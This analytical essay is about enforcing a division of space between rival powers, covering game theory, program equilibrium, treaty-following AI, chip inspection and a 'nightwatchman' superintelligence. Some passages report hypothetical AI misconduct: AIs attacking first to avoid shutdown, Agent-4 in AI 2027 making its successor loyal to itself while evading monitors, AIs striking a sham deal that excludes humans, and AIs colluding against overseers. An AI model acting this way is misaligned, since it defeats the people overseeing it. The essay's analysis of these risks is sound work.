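In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein try to give AIs a reason to include people. The paper considers AIs whose abilities fall within a wide range around human level and whose goals conflict with ours. People want to switch such an AI off, and the AI expects this, so each side has reason to strike first. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

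The paper argues that the law could change this game by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for some computing time. In the model, a bargain gives each side 3 units. Each side would like to take the other's goods without giving anything in return, but the threat of a lawsuit prevents this, and after every successful exchange they can make another. The numbers are only illustrative.

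| What the two sides do | Payoffs without contract and property rights | Payoffs with them |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per exchange, more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges |

Without these rights, an AI that expects people to leave it alone still gains 2,000 by attacking. With them, attacking would make it lose the later exchanges, which are eventually worth more than anything it could seize.

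Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so the two sides also need some trust. If the exchanges together are worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to trade too. If they are worth 14,000, a likelihood of 10 per cent is enough.

The parties must also value future trade enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth *D* times the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − *D*), which is more than 5,000 only if *D* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a party can value next year up to about 20 per cent less than this year and still prefer peace, but with one a year, it can value next year at most 0.06 per cent less. The same limit applies to the chance that trade ends for some other reason, so a party that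 expects to be much stronger soon, or fears that its rival will be, may not wait for the profits.

The paper cites some evidence that trade between people can encourage peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. However, this evidence comes from places with courts and police, so it doesn't show how well trade would keep the peace without them.

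It is also unclear how long each side would have something the other wants. The paper relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone worse than you at every task if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. It might pay people to look after its servers even if it could do the job better, because people do not need chips to work. If it is short of energy instead, people compete with it for energy, and its best plan is to take over the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein expect cooperation to survive large increases in AI power, but accept that it would fail if an AI could win a conflict with almost no losses and needed nothing from anyone, because that AI would have no reason to trade.

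A and B would each have a superintelligence, so they are better matched, and they might have a lot to sell each other in the early years. But sending goods between stars is very expensive, so they would probably trade mostly information, and two mature civilisations might eventually have little left to teach each other.

The proposal itself needs some enforcement. Its contracts hold because a neutral court can penalize whoever breaks them. The paper also recommends against giving AIs the right to improve themselves, the right to copy themselves or a broad right to privacy, since each could let them gain power quickly or hide their actions. These restrictions resemble the arms limits that A and B would need, and someone has to check that the AIs obey them.

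### Fear of a common disaster

The most optimistic argument about enforcement is that states will hold back because building superintelligence is so dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed and care above all about their own survival. It argues that a race would then be a terrible idea. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

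They conclude that the parties face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their description implies that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although the printed table has these two figures reversed.

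Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth to it 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). It should hold back if *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Inspections can therefore be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman point out that an attempt to build superintelligence would currently need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They think fear of war might be all the enforcement a treaty needs.

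The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer gets 9 instead of 2, holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If a lone racer gets more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a state should race even if it is certain that the other won't. A government that thinks it can control the system and wants to dominate the world may well see the payoffs this way. Katzke and Futerman rule out the desire for domination by assuming that states want security rather than conquest. That assumption is fair when arguing against someone who shares it, but A and B cannot be sure that it is true of each other.

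More importantly for a partition, the argument concerns the period before superintelligence exists. It depends on both sides fearing what might happen while one of them is building a superintelligence. Once A has one that it can control, A no longer needs to fear a failed attempt, and no rival can threaten it with war. If rivals could still deter A, its superintelligence would not give it the decisive advantage that the paper assumes. Inspection also becomes harder, because the paper's case for it depends partly on superintelligence having no role in the ordinary economy. A treaty of this kind could give A and B several years to negotiate a partition, but something else would have to protect the partition afterwards.

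### Watchers that watch each other

Peterson and colleagues do not want any single agent in charge. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines with conflicting aims, and that it serves human interests fairly well because so many of its interactions are voluntary. If engineers know enough to control what the first powerful AI does, they should also be able to prevent it from taking over. They could then release many such AIs, each working for different people and none able to dominate the others.

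The authors' model is the United States Constitution. They say its framers mainly wanted to avoid tyranny rather than find an ideal ruler, so they set parts of the government against each other. The authors similarly object to proposals to give one AI the right values, because these make everyone's safety depend on philosophical questions that people have failed to settle for thousands of years.

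They also propose an "Inheritance Day", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, on which everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. People could sell their shares, but a trust would hold back most of each share and release it gradually, so that nobody could lose everything through an early mistake. Later generations would depend on what their parents or others chose to give them.

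However, Drexler thought the scheme could support many different ways of life if "active shields" protected people from aggression and theft. An active shield is a network of automatic defences that detects and responds to weapons. In the version that Peterson and colleagues describe, the defences also monitor one another and act immediately against any that malfunction. They could withhold what they observe from people unless it meets criteria that everyone had agreed on beforehand. Peterson and colleagues say the complete system would hold "an effective monopoly of force".

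This design is still a shared enforcer, because its many parts follow the same rules, and the parties have to agree on those rules before anyone switches the system on. The case for it is an argument against rule by one mind rather than against enforcement. It may be better than rule by one mind, since no single corrupt watcher could take over.

The system would also be hard to start. Peterson and colleagues want all parties to install it at the same moment, after working out the design openly. But whoever is ready first could use the same technology to attack, and others might strike early because they fear this. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer.

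### What one reckless holder could do

If defence turns out to be strong enough to prevent any conquest, A and B will keep whatever they have settled, and much of the previous section's case for an enforcer will disappear. But a holder that cannot conquer its neighbours may still be able to harm them.

The mildest harm is waste in the race for unclaimed territory. Peterson and colleagues describe the effort to get there first as a pure loss. A standard result about contests gives an idea of its size. If each competitor's chance of winning a prize is proportional to its effort, two equal competitors will together spend half the prize's value, and ten will spend nine tenths of it. Even if B never loses a battle, it might use up most of the value of its half in reaching it.

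Physical catastrophes would be much worse. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists several that might destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy. Self-replicating machines could travel from star to star and destroy what they find. Strange matter, a hypothetical substance, might convert ordinary matter it touches into more of itself. False vacuum decay would arrive without warning. Stone argues that without very widespread and effective government, such a catastrophe becomes almost inevitable as independent settlements multiply.

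The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose there are *N* settled star systems, and each has an independent chance *p* per century of setting off a catastrophe that spreads everywhere. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

which is very close to 1 − e<sup>−*pN*</sup> when *p* is small. With 10 billion systems and a risk of one in a billion for each, the chance is 99.995 per cent in the first century. If the risk is only one in a trillion, the chance is about 1 per cent per century, which sounds tolerable. But it reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 years and 99.995 per cent after 100,000 years, which is roughly how long light takes to cross the Milky Way.

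This calculation can easily mislead, because the risks are not independent. All the systems share the same laws of physics, so if false vacuum decay is impossible, it is impossible in every system, however many there are. If there is a 20 per cent chance that some catastrophe of this kind is possible, the total risk can approach 20 per cent as settlements multiply, but it cannot exceed that. Stone's own probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation has varied between 20 and 70 per cent.

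One reply to Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that most of these disasters either allow some defence, as with self-replicating machines, or depend on doubtful physics. Another points out that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could eventually get beyond each other's reach, so even the worst catastrophe might leave some settlements alive. These are good reasons to doubt that everyone is doomed, but people in a settled galaxy could still lose it, and a 10 per cent chance of that would justify a great deal of prevention.

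The behaviour of the settlements may not be independent either. If all 10 billion systems run copies of one AI designed never to perform a dangerous experiment, the total risk is roughly the chance that this AI has a flaw, which might be one in a million rather than near certainty. But any flaw would be present in every system. The nightwatchman proposal relies on this kind of correlation because it places the same guard in every settlement.

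A low average risk can also mislead. If billions of systems are perfectly safe but ten have reckless holders, each with a one in ten chance per century of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 65 per cent. The good behaviour of the rest does nothing to reduce that risk. However, the risk could fall over time. If it starts at 1 per cent per century for the whole galaxy and halves every century, it adds up to only about 2 per cent over all of time. This might happen if civilisations quickly learn which experiments to avoid, but everyone able to perform them would have to act on that knowledge.

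Deterrence, trade and good defences do little about a danger like this. Whoever runs the experiment may be careless rather than hostile, or may not mind dying, and afterwards there would be nobody left to punish or sue. Someone has to stop the experiment before it happens, which may mean intervening in the territory of someone who has attacked nobody.

The torment of captive minds, which Yudkowsky feared, raises the same issue of intervention, although the harm may never cross a border. Here each case adds to the harm, rather than one case ending everything. If one owner in a million kept such captives in a galaxy of 10 billion separately owned systems, 10,000 systems would hold victims. Neighbours who cared could offer to pay these owners to stop, but this would give other owners a reason to threaten the same thing. They could also try to use force, but the stronger the defences that keep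 the peace between A and B, the safer these owners would be.

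## Treaties kept by the parties' own AI systems

A can promise today to respect B's half, but B cannot inspect A's government to see how it will behave once A is stronger. But others can read software before it runs. If A handed its decisions about war and expansion to a program that keeps the treaty, and B could read that program, B would no longer have to rely on A's promise. If B did the same, each side's own AI would hold it to the deal, and the blocs might not need an enforcer.

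### Promises that the other side can read

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out the simplest version of this idea. Each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them. Because a program is a file, one program can read another before choosing an action.

Suppose A and B must each decide once, simultaneously, whether to keep or break the treaty. The table shows how many of 100 units of resources each would get.

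| | B keeps the treaty | B breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the treaty | 50 each | 10 for A, 70 for B |
| A breaks the treaty | 70 for A, 10 for B | 35 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides break the treaty and end up with 35.

Each side can submit a program that keeps the treaty if the other side's program is identical to it and breaks the treaty otherwise. If both sides submit this program, each gets 50. If A submits anything else, the programs differ, so B's program breaks the treaty and A gets at most 35. Neither side can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The equilibrium holds even though the game is played only once, so it does not depend on the victim being able to retaliate later.

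Even with these programs, both blocs can still end up breaking the treaty. If B submits a program that always breaks it, A can do no better than break it too. The blocs therefore have to agree on the text of the program beforehand.

A and B also each need to know that the program they read is the one that will act. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs both programs, and he assumes that the players carry out the actions the programs select. A and B have no such computer, so B may read a peaceful program without knowing whether it controls A's missiles.

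### When the code differs

Exact matching is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a C++ program and its Python equivalent would break the treaty, although both are written to keep it. A and B would have built their AIs separately, so the code would not match. Even if it did, a software update to one AI could end the match and start a war.

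In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced matching with proof. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, FairBot will never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots that meet will both keep the treaty, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let *P* be the statement that both keep the treaty. If a proof of *P* exists, each program will find it, learn from it that the other will cooperate, and cooperate as well. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true, and anyone who reads the two programs can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever a suitable proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system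 can also prove the statement itself. A proof of *P* therefore exists, so both programs find it and keep the treaty.

The two FairBots can use different programming languages, and their rules of proof can even contradict each other in places, as long as the rules share a sufficient core. A real computer can't search for proofs forever, but the 2016 paper shows that a FairBot with a limited search also works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

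A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and cooperates if the simulated program does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright. If the probability of that is 5 per cent, this takes about 20 simulations on average. With three parties, each simulation has to start two more, and the number can grow without limit. A method that works for two blocs may therefore fail for a thousand colonies, at least in this simple form.

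An AI that keeps the treaty unconditionally is a poor choice for B because other programs can exploit it. B is safer with an AI that keeps the treaty only with those who also keep it. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would not cooperate with a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally.

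These programs are all a few lines long, whereas a superintelligence may be an enormous neural network that nobody wrote by hand. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, describes how a company can write down rules for its AI and train the AI on them, but can't check whether the training worked. B would need a far better way to inspect A's AI than anyone had in 2025.

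Partial knowledge may still help. Duclaux and colleagues let programs see only some information about their opponents, and in their experiments more transparency allowed more cooperation. They ran the experiments because they worry about AIs that cooperate against the people overseeing them, and A and B should worry about this too. Their AIs can make a deal that neither government knows about if the AIs can read each other much better than people can read either of them.

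### Designs for real treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, want states to use AI agents that generally obey their owners but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. One of their examples is a leading state's promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. This promise faces the same commitment problem as the partition. If the AI systems that run the leader's economy and army refuse to break the promise, the leader can't easily break it.

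They argue that without such a clause, AI would make treaties weaker than they are now. Today, a government that wants to cheat needs people to help it, and some of them will object, leak documents or fear prosecution. An AI loyal to the government and indifferent to the law would do none of this. It might even cheat without an order if it judged that cheating would help, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to.

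A treaty-following AI has to decide what the treaty forbids. A's AI may sincerely conclude that a fleet of mining ships is allowed, while B's may conclude that it is a banned arms build-up. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss letting AIs use the existing international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up special bodies to settle disputes. Such bodies would give the parties a shared judge, even if each side's own AI carried out the verdicts.

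*AI 2027* goes further and replaces both sides' AIs with one. In the ending where the United States keeps racing, both countries have built huge arsenals by 2029, and their AIs propose a joint successor called Consensus-1. Officially, it is designed to want both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. This goal is closer to a merged target than to a thin one. The deal is also a sham, because neither AI has the goals its makers intended. The compromise they build into Consensus-1 is between their own goals, and humans have no part in it.

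According to the scenario, the method itself could work if engineers knew how to control what a superintelligence wants. The two sides would design a successor that always obeys the treaty, then gradually move their computers over to it while each watches the other. If each side starts with 100 units of strength and A defects when 30 per cent of each side's systems have changed over, A keeps 70 units. It must fight the 30 that now obey the treaty as well as all 100 of B's. A is therefore outmatched by 130 to 70, and cheating becomes less attractive as more machines change over.

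The start of the changeover is more dangerous, especially if the sides are unequal. If A is twice as strong as B, A has more strength on its side than against it until a quarter of its systems have changed over. B would want A to go first, but A would have little reason to agree unless it had something to fear from B.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), applies the same idea to an agreement among three AIs to divide space. One gets half, another gets a quarter, and an AI that serves the United States and its allies gets the remaining quarter. The three AIs design a new Consensus-1 to enforce both this division and a public arms treaty. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories spend nearly a year making chips that can run nothing else. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing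 power and hope that less than 5 per cent of the total is hidden from them.

These are stories, so they are weak evidence about what would happen. But in both, the forecasters imagined AIs that could negotiate in great detail and still had them build a common enforcer instead of relying on one another's promises.

### Inspectors and hidden machines

B could also ask to inspect A's systems. But A can hide a violation if it controls what the inspectors see, and B can spy on A or invent an excuse for war if it controls the inspection. One participant in an online discussion about owning galaxies suggested an arrangement borrowed from nuclear safeguards, in which different parties would choose the inspectors, visits would be random, and no single party would hold all the sensors or all the evidence.

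The same participant doubted that this would be enough, because inspectors can conspire and false accusations can serve as weapons. Both problems are hard to fix at once. If any one of three inspectors can raise the alarm, a single dishonest one can accuse A falsely, but if two have to agree, A can prevent an alarm by bribing only two. Another participant answered that both sides could jointly build an AI inspector that wants to stay neutral and is clever enough to notice when someone is trying to fool it. Such an inspector would help, but it would be one more agent whose aims both sides must approve.

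Even a perfect inspector can examine only the machines it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the rule that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under someone's control. This rule is demanding for treaty-following AI because B is not safe if A's government uses a thousand systems with the clause but one company in A's territory has an equally capable system without it.

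The paper applies the rule to agreements that limit AI development on Earth. Inspectors would have to stop the chips they monitor from doing forbidden work, track every new chip from the factory, and find the chips that already exist. According to the paper, the search for existing chips will probably fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s, powerful AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A hundred H100s fit into an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. The paper does not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if their owners try to hide them.

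Of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in their data, perhaps a million, or about 5 per cent, have no known owner. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments hope to have missed no more than that share. Whether a hidden 5 per cent is dangerous depends on what the other 95 per cent can do. If the other chips run AIs that obey the treaty and search for violators, the AIs on the hidden chips would probably lose an open fight, but they might still be able to design a weapon against which having more chips is no defence.

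Most of this depends on conditions that won't last. Chip tracking works because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, but by year 100 A may have factories throughout its part of the solar system. By year one million, B would have to search galaxies that it can see only as they were long ago. By then, inspection can do little unless A's first settlers took the clause with them and their descendants still have it.

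### Clauses that disappear

An AI that keeps the treaty may help build one that doesn't. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company uses its best system, Agent-4, to build the next one, Agent-5. Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written rules, and the older AIs that monitor Agent-4 understand too little of its work to prove anything. A's government could deliberately get around the treaty by asking a treaty-following AI for help with a seemingly innocent research project, then using the results to train a system without the clause.

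The clause must therefore also forbid the AI from building, or helping anyone else build, a capable system that lacks the clause. Over long periods, the clause must survive many redesigns. If each new generation of AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that it survives a thousand generations is only about 37 per cent. A civilisation that stops redesigning its AIs could preserve the clause much more reliably, because computers can copy files almost perfectly. But A may not want to stop improving its AIs for B's sake.

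Owners can also retrain their AI. If A's engineers can change the AI's goals whenever they like, the clause binds A only for as long as A wants it to. If the AI resists all changes, B can rely on it, but nobody can correct a mistake in it. A badly written clause might permanently classify an asteroid defence as a weapon.

A and B could agree that any change needs both sides' permission. This seems the most sensible solution, but it gives B a veto over the most powerful machine in A's territory. A would have to be sure that B would not use the veto to extract concessions.

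### Commitment as a weapon

A party that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. In a 2025 report on the risks of many interacting AI systems, Hammond and colleagues list extortion among the dangers of more credible commitment.

Tennenholtz's theorem shows how this can happen. Programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the table above, that minimum is 35. Programs can therefore sustain the fair treaty, which gives each side 50, but also many unfair ones.

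Suppose A first publishes a program that keeps the treaty with a probability of 65 per cent if B's program always keeps it, and always breaks the treaty if B's program does anything else. B gets 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 10 = 36 if its program always keeps the treaty, and at most 35 otherwise. So B should choose a program that always keeps the treaty, and A gets 57.

B can try to protect itself by committing first to reject any deal that gives it less than half. But if each side commits to its own demand before reading the other's, both programs break the treaty and both sides get 35. Inspectable code helps most when the parties have already agreed on what is fair, and it may make things worse if they race to commit before agreeing.

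### Whether the enforcer has gone

Even if engineers solve all these problems and every powerful AI carries the same clause, the clause's instructions for responding to violations by others will still matter a great deal.

The AIs that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe mainly refuse to take part in violations. If every capable system refuses, nobody violates the treaty and no enforcement is needed. But if one hidden system lacks the clause, a rule that only requires refusal gives the other systems no reason to stop it. B must then defend itself, as it would without a treaty.

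The jointly built AI in *AI 2027* does more. *AI 2027* expects a country's own infrastructure to find and expose that country's secret data centres. If country A's systems act against A when it cheats, and country B's act against B, together they are a shared enforcer with a narrow target, the treaty clause, even though each part stands on its owner's land.

Two readers of the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, Russell and Carl, argued about a very similar case. Yudkowsky feared that an owner might fill a private solar system with captives to torture. Russell thought the solution was obvious. A hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the owner with lasers powered by whole stars. Carl replied that a widely shared moral code with provisions for spreading and defending it is one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. Russell answered that if the word covers so much, the world already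 has a singleton and nobody would object to keeping it.

Carl is right about the definition, but Russell's neighbours meet it only if they act reliably and win against any challenger. A galaxy in which they always did so would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The present world is not one, because states break international norms and often go unpunished.

Carl also doubted that the neighbours would come. If stopping the torturer takes ninety of the hundred neighbours and each of them loses something by helping, every neighbour would prefer to be one of the ten who stay at home. Russell suggested that the punishers could seize some of the offender's resources for themselves. That would bring more of them, but it would also let them gain by punishing someone innocent. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can see tortured minds from outside a solar system. Russell thought that a healthy society could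 require its members to account for how they use their resources. Both of Russell's proposals add to the code that the neighbours have to share.

Program equilibrium is a real objection to the claim that the parties' AIs must share values. FairBot works without any concern for its opponent or for peace, so A might submit such a program for purely selfish reasons. But the two programs must use the same definition of "keep the treaty", or a proof that the other side will keep it is useless. A and B wouldn't have to agree on why anyone should obey, but they would have to agree on what counts as an attack, an arms build-up or a theft, which is most of what they would have to agree on for a separate enforcer.

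The parties' own AIs may be able to replace a separate enforcer, but they still need a common list of rules. The remaining dispute is whether one agent should hold the power to enforce those rules or many should share it.

Sharing enforcement among the parties' AIs protects against isolated failures. Suppose three blocs have equally strong AIs, and each AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of ignoring the clause. The chance that at least two ignore it, and so outnumber any that still follows it, is about 0.7 per cent. A single enforcer built to the same standard would fail 5 per cent of the time. The advantage disappears if all three blocs use the same training method and it leaves the same flaw in every AI.

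A separate enforcer can stay stronger than any bloc, but the strength of a distributed enforcer depends on who owns its parts. If A's economy grows to nine times the size of B's, about nine tenths of the systems meant to restrain A will be in A's territory and maintained by A's engineers. B is then safe only if A's own systems would enforce the treaty against A, and B has to ensure this while it is still strong enough to insist on it.

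## An enforcer in every settlement: the nightwatchman proposal

B could try to secure this before anyone leaves the Solar System by insisting that every ship carry the same enforcer. Forethought worked out a plan of this kind in August 2026. Its nightwatchman is a superintelligence that travels with the settlers and stays stronger than they are. It enforces a few prohibitions and otherwise leaves them to govern themselves.

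The plan grew out of a one-sentence suggestion in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that every probe sent to settle another star system might have to carry a nightwatchman to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement also considers releasing space in stages, with a tenth of all resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. Someone would have to keep settlers out of whatever had not yet been released.

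The idea predates both texts. Neyman proposed a similar enforcer for Earth in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, and later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering nearly the same idea in 2022, under nearly the same name.

### Why a distant capital cannot keep order

Empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Forethought takes this observation from Kevin Kohler and adds that nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows. A message travelling at the speed of light reaches Neptune in about four hours, so a government on Earth could run the Solar System. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years, about 17 times the three-month limit, and one to Andromeda would take about 2.5 million years,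 or ten million times the limit.

Suppose settlers from A seize a star system in Andromeda that belongs to B and launch probes towards unclaimed galaxies further out at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The capital, in the Milky Way, responds at once with a fleet that travels at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light.

| Years after the offence | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The settlers seize B's system and launch their probes |
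| 2.5 million | The news reaches the capital, and the fleet leaves |
| 5 million | The fleet reaches Andromeda |
| 7.5 million | The capital learns whether the fleet succeeded |

The settlers have had five million years to use the stolen system and build defences around it. The probes are now almost five million light years beyond Andromeda. The fleet gains on them by less than a hundredth of a light year per year, so it needs another 550 million years to catch them, even if they never stop to found colonies. Hanson noted the same difficulty over much shorter distances in 1998, writing that by the time enforcers arrive, new seeds have been flying for years in unknown directions.

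Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that everyone could attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson answered that everyone would then have to treat any probe that couldn't prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that outlaws who stayed ahead of the law-abiding settlers might not care. A nightwatchman on board each probe could serve as proof of ancestry. But it wouldn't help against outlaws who are already out of reach, so somebody has to stop outlaws before they leave.

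The threat of a late punishment might still deter some offenders. Settlers who discount the future by only one part in a million per year would give a penalty five million years away less than 1 per cent of its full weight. Settlers who care equally about all the billions of years their stars will burn would take it more seriously, since five million years is a small part of that time. But they could also expect to be far better defended by the time the fleet came.

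No one could respond to false vacuum decay, however far away they were. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger it deliberately.

Forethought concludes that enforcement must be local and must prevent violations instead of punishing them. The proposal therefore puts an enforcer in every inhabited star system. A regional capital in Andromeda would not be local enough, because that galaxy is well over 100,000 light years across.

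### How the nightwatchman would work

The first rule is that no probe leaves the Solar System without a nightwatchman. Forethought would be willing to exempt probes that fly very slowly or carry no self-replicating technology, since these threaten nobody. Any probe that could win a race for territory or cause a galactic disaster needs a nightwatchman from the start. Suppose settlers leave for a star 50 light years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and a nightwatchman follows ten years later at 99 per cent. It arrives about five years after the settlers, who may by then have enough industry to destroy it.

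Once it arrives, the nightwatchman must be able to defeat anyone in the settlement, and it must keep that ability as the settlement grows. If it starts out ten times as strong as the settlers and grows by 50 per cent a year while their strength doubles each year, they overtake it in just over eight years. It therefore has to keep up with their growth or limit it. Neyman wants his version to keep improving itself, because a stronger nightwatchman can safely let others build more capable AI systems. He suggests that it could earn the resources for this by taking part in the economy.

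The nightwatchman would also watch for rivals by monitoring heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences. Any new superintelligence would have to share the nightwatchman's aims or be unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman would probably also need to audit how people use their computers, either directly or through a delegate it trusts.

How closely the nightwatchman has to watch depends on how small a dangerous machine can be. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes nearly as much energy as humanity now uses in a year, and a launch site on that scale would be hard to hide. But a one-gram probe needs only the energy a large power station produces in about six days. If a gram of machinery is enough to start a colony, the nightwatchman must inspect far more than the largest factories.

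When the settlement sends out probes, the nightwatchman lets them go only if they carry a copy of it and obey any rules against racing. One such rule might be a speed limit of 99 per cent of the speed of light. Travelling to Andromeda at 99.9 per cent takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram and shortens the 2.5-million-year trip by only about 23,000 years. Settlers whose claim is secure have little reason to spend the extra energy, but settlers who would otherwise lose a galaxy might. The limit has to apply everywhere because, as Hanson told Wei Dai, even a well-ordered region would fear falling behind its neighbours.

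Each copy checks the next departure, so the enforcer spreads as far as the settlers do. One failure can undo this, because a settlement without a working nightwatchman can send out unguarded probes, and if it lies at the frontier, nobody is ahead to stop them. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. Keeping that number to 0.01 across 10 billion settlements would require each nightwatchman to have at most a one in a trillion chance of ever failing. No existing system is that reliable, but Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and software with mathematical proofs of correctness will eventually make it possible.

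Inside the settlement, the nightwatchman blocks a list of forbidden acts, such as seizing property, risking the destruction of the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It may rarely need to use force. In Neyman's example, his enforcer sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and warns Russia that the invasion will fail. If Russia invades anyway, the enforcer destroys its weapons without hurting anyone. Checks can be stricter for some acts than others. Forethought would tolerate a few people evading a tax but wants extremely robust surveillance against false vacuum decay.

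Finally, the nightwatchman accepts new rules from a legitimate authority. If everyone votes for a new prohibition, or scientists discover another way to destroy the universe, every copy should change its behaviour. This is the weakest part of the mechanism, because updates suffer the same delay that makes a distant capital useless. To hold a vote that includes Andromeda, the Milky Way must send out the question, wait for the answers and then send out the result, which takes 7.5 million years. The nightwatchmen's method of detecting forged updates would also have to keep working for all that time. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages. Forethought replies that people will probably know which disasters are physically possible before they leave the Solar System, so it expects to need few scientific updates. That seems reasonable for physics,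 but people may keep changing their minds about what to forbid.

The same delay affects disputes over what the existing rules mean, since a nightwatchman in Andromeda can't consult a court on Earth. Neyman suggests his enforcer could simulate a chosen panel of people and follow whatever agreement they reach. Every copy of the enforcer could carry the same panel, so settlements that never communicate would still apply the rules the same way.

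Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others, although nobody would be left to prevent torture. The nightwatchmen in Andromeda and the Milky Way would need a different reason to switch off, because gravity keeps those two galaxies within reach of each other.

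### Contracts and taxes between galaxies

A nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people who will never meet. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use some of his resources for hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy runs copies of Earl on his computers. This is a moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different values each give up something they care about less than what they get.

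Forethought does not explain why Earl wouldn't run the copies himself. One possible reason is that Earl wants copies in a second galaxy in case something destroys the first, and Andy wants the same for hedonium.

Earl has no good way to check that Andy is keeping his side of the bargain. From a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl. Even if Earl could tell the difference, he would discover any cheating 2.5 million years late, after producing hedonium all that time for nothing. Andy's other trading partners might find out even later.

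Suppose that the deal is worth *b* a year to each of them and costs each of them *c* a year, and that both discount the future at a rate *r* per year. If Andy cheats from the start, he receives *b* for the *L* years until Earl finds out and stops. He does better by keeping the deal only if

e<sup>−*rL*</sup> > *c*/*b*.

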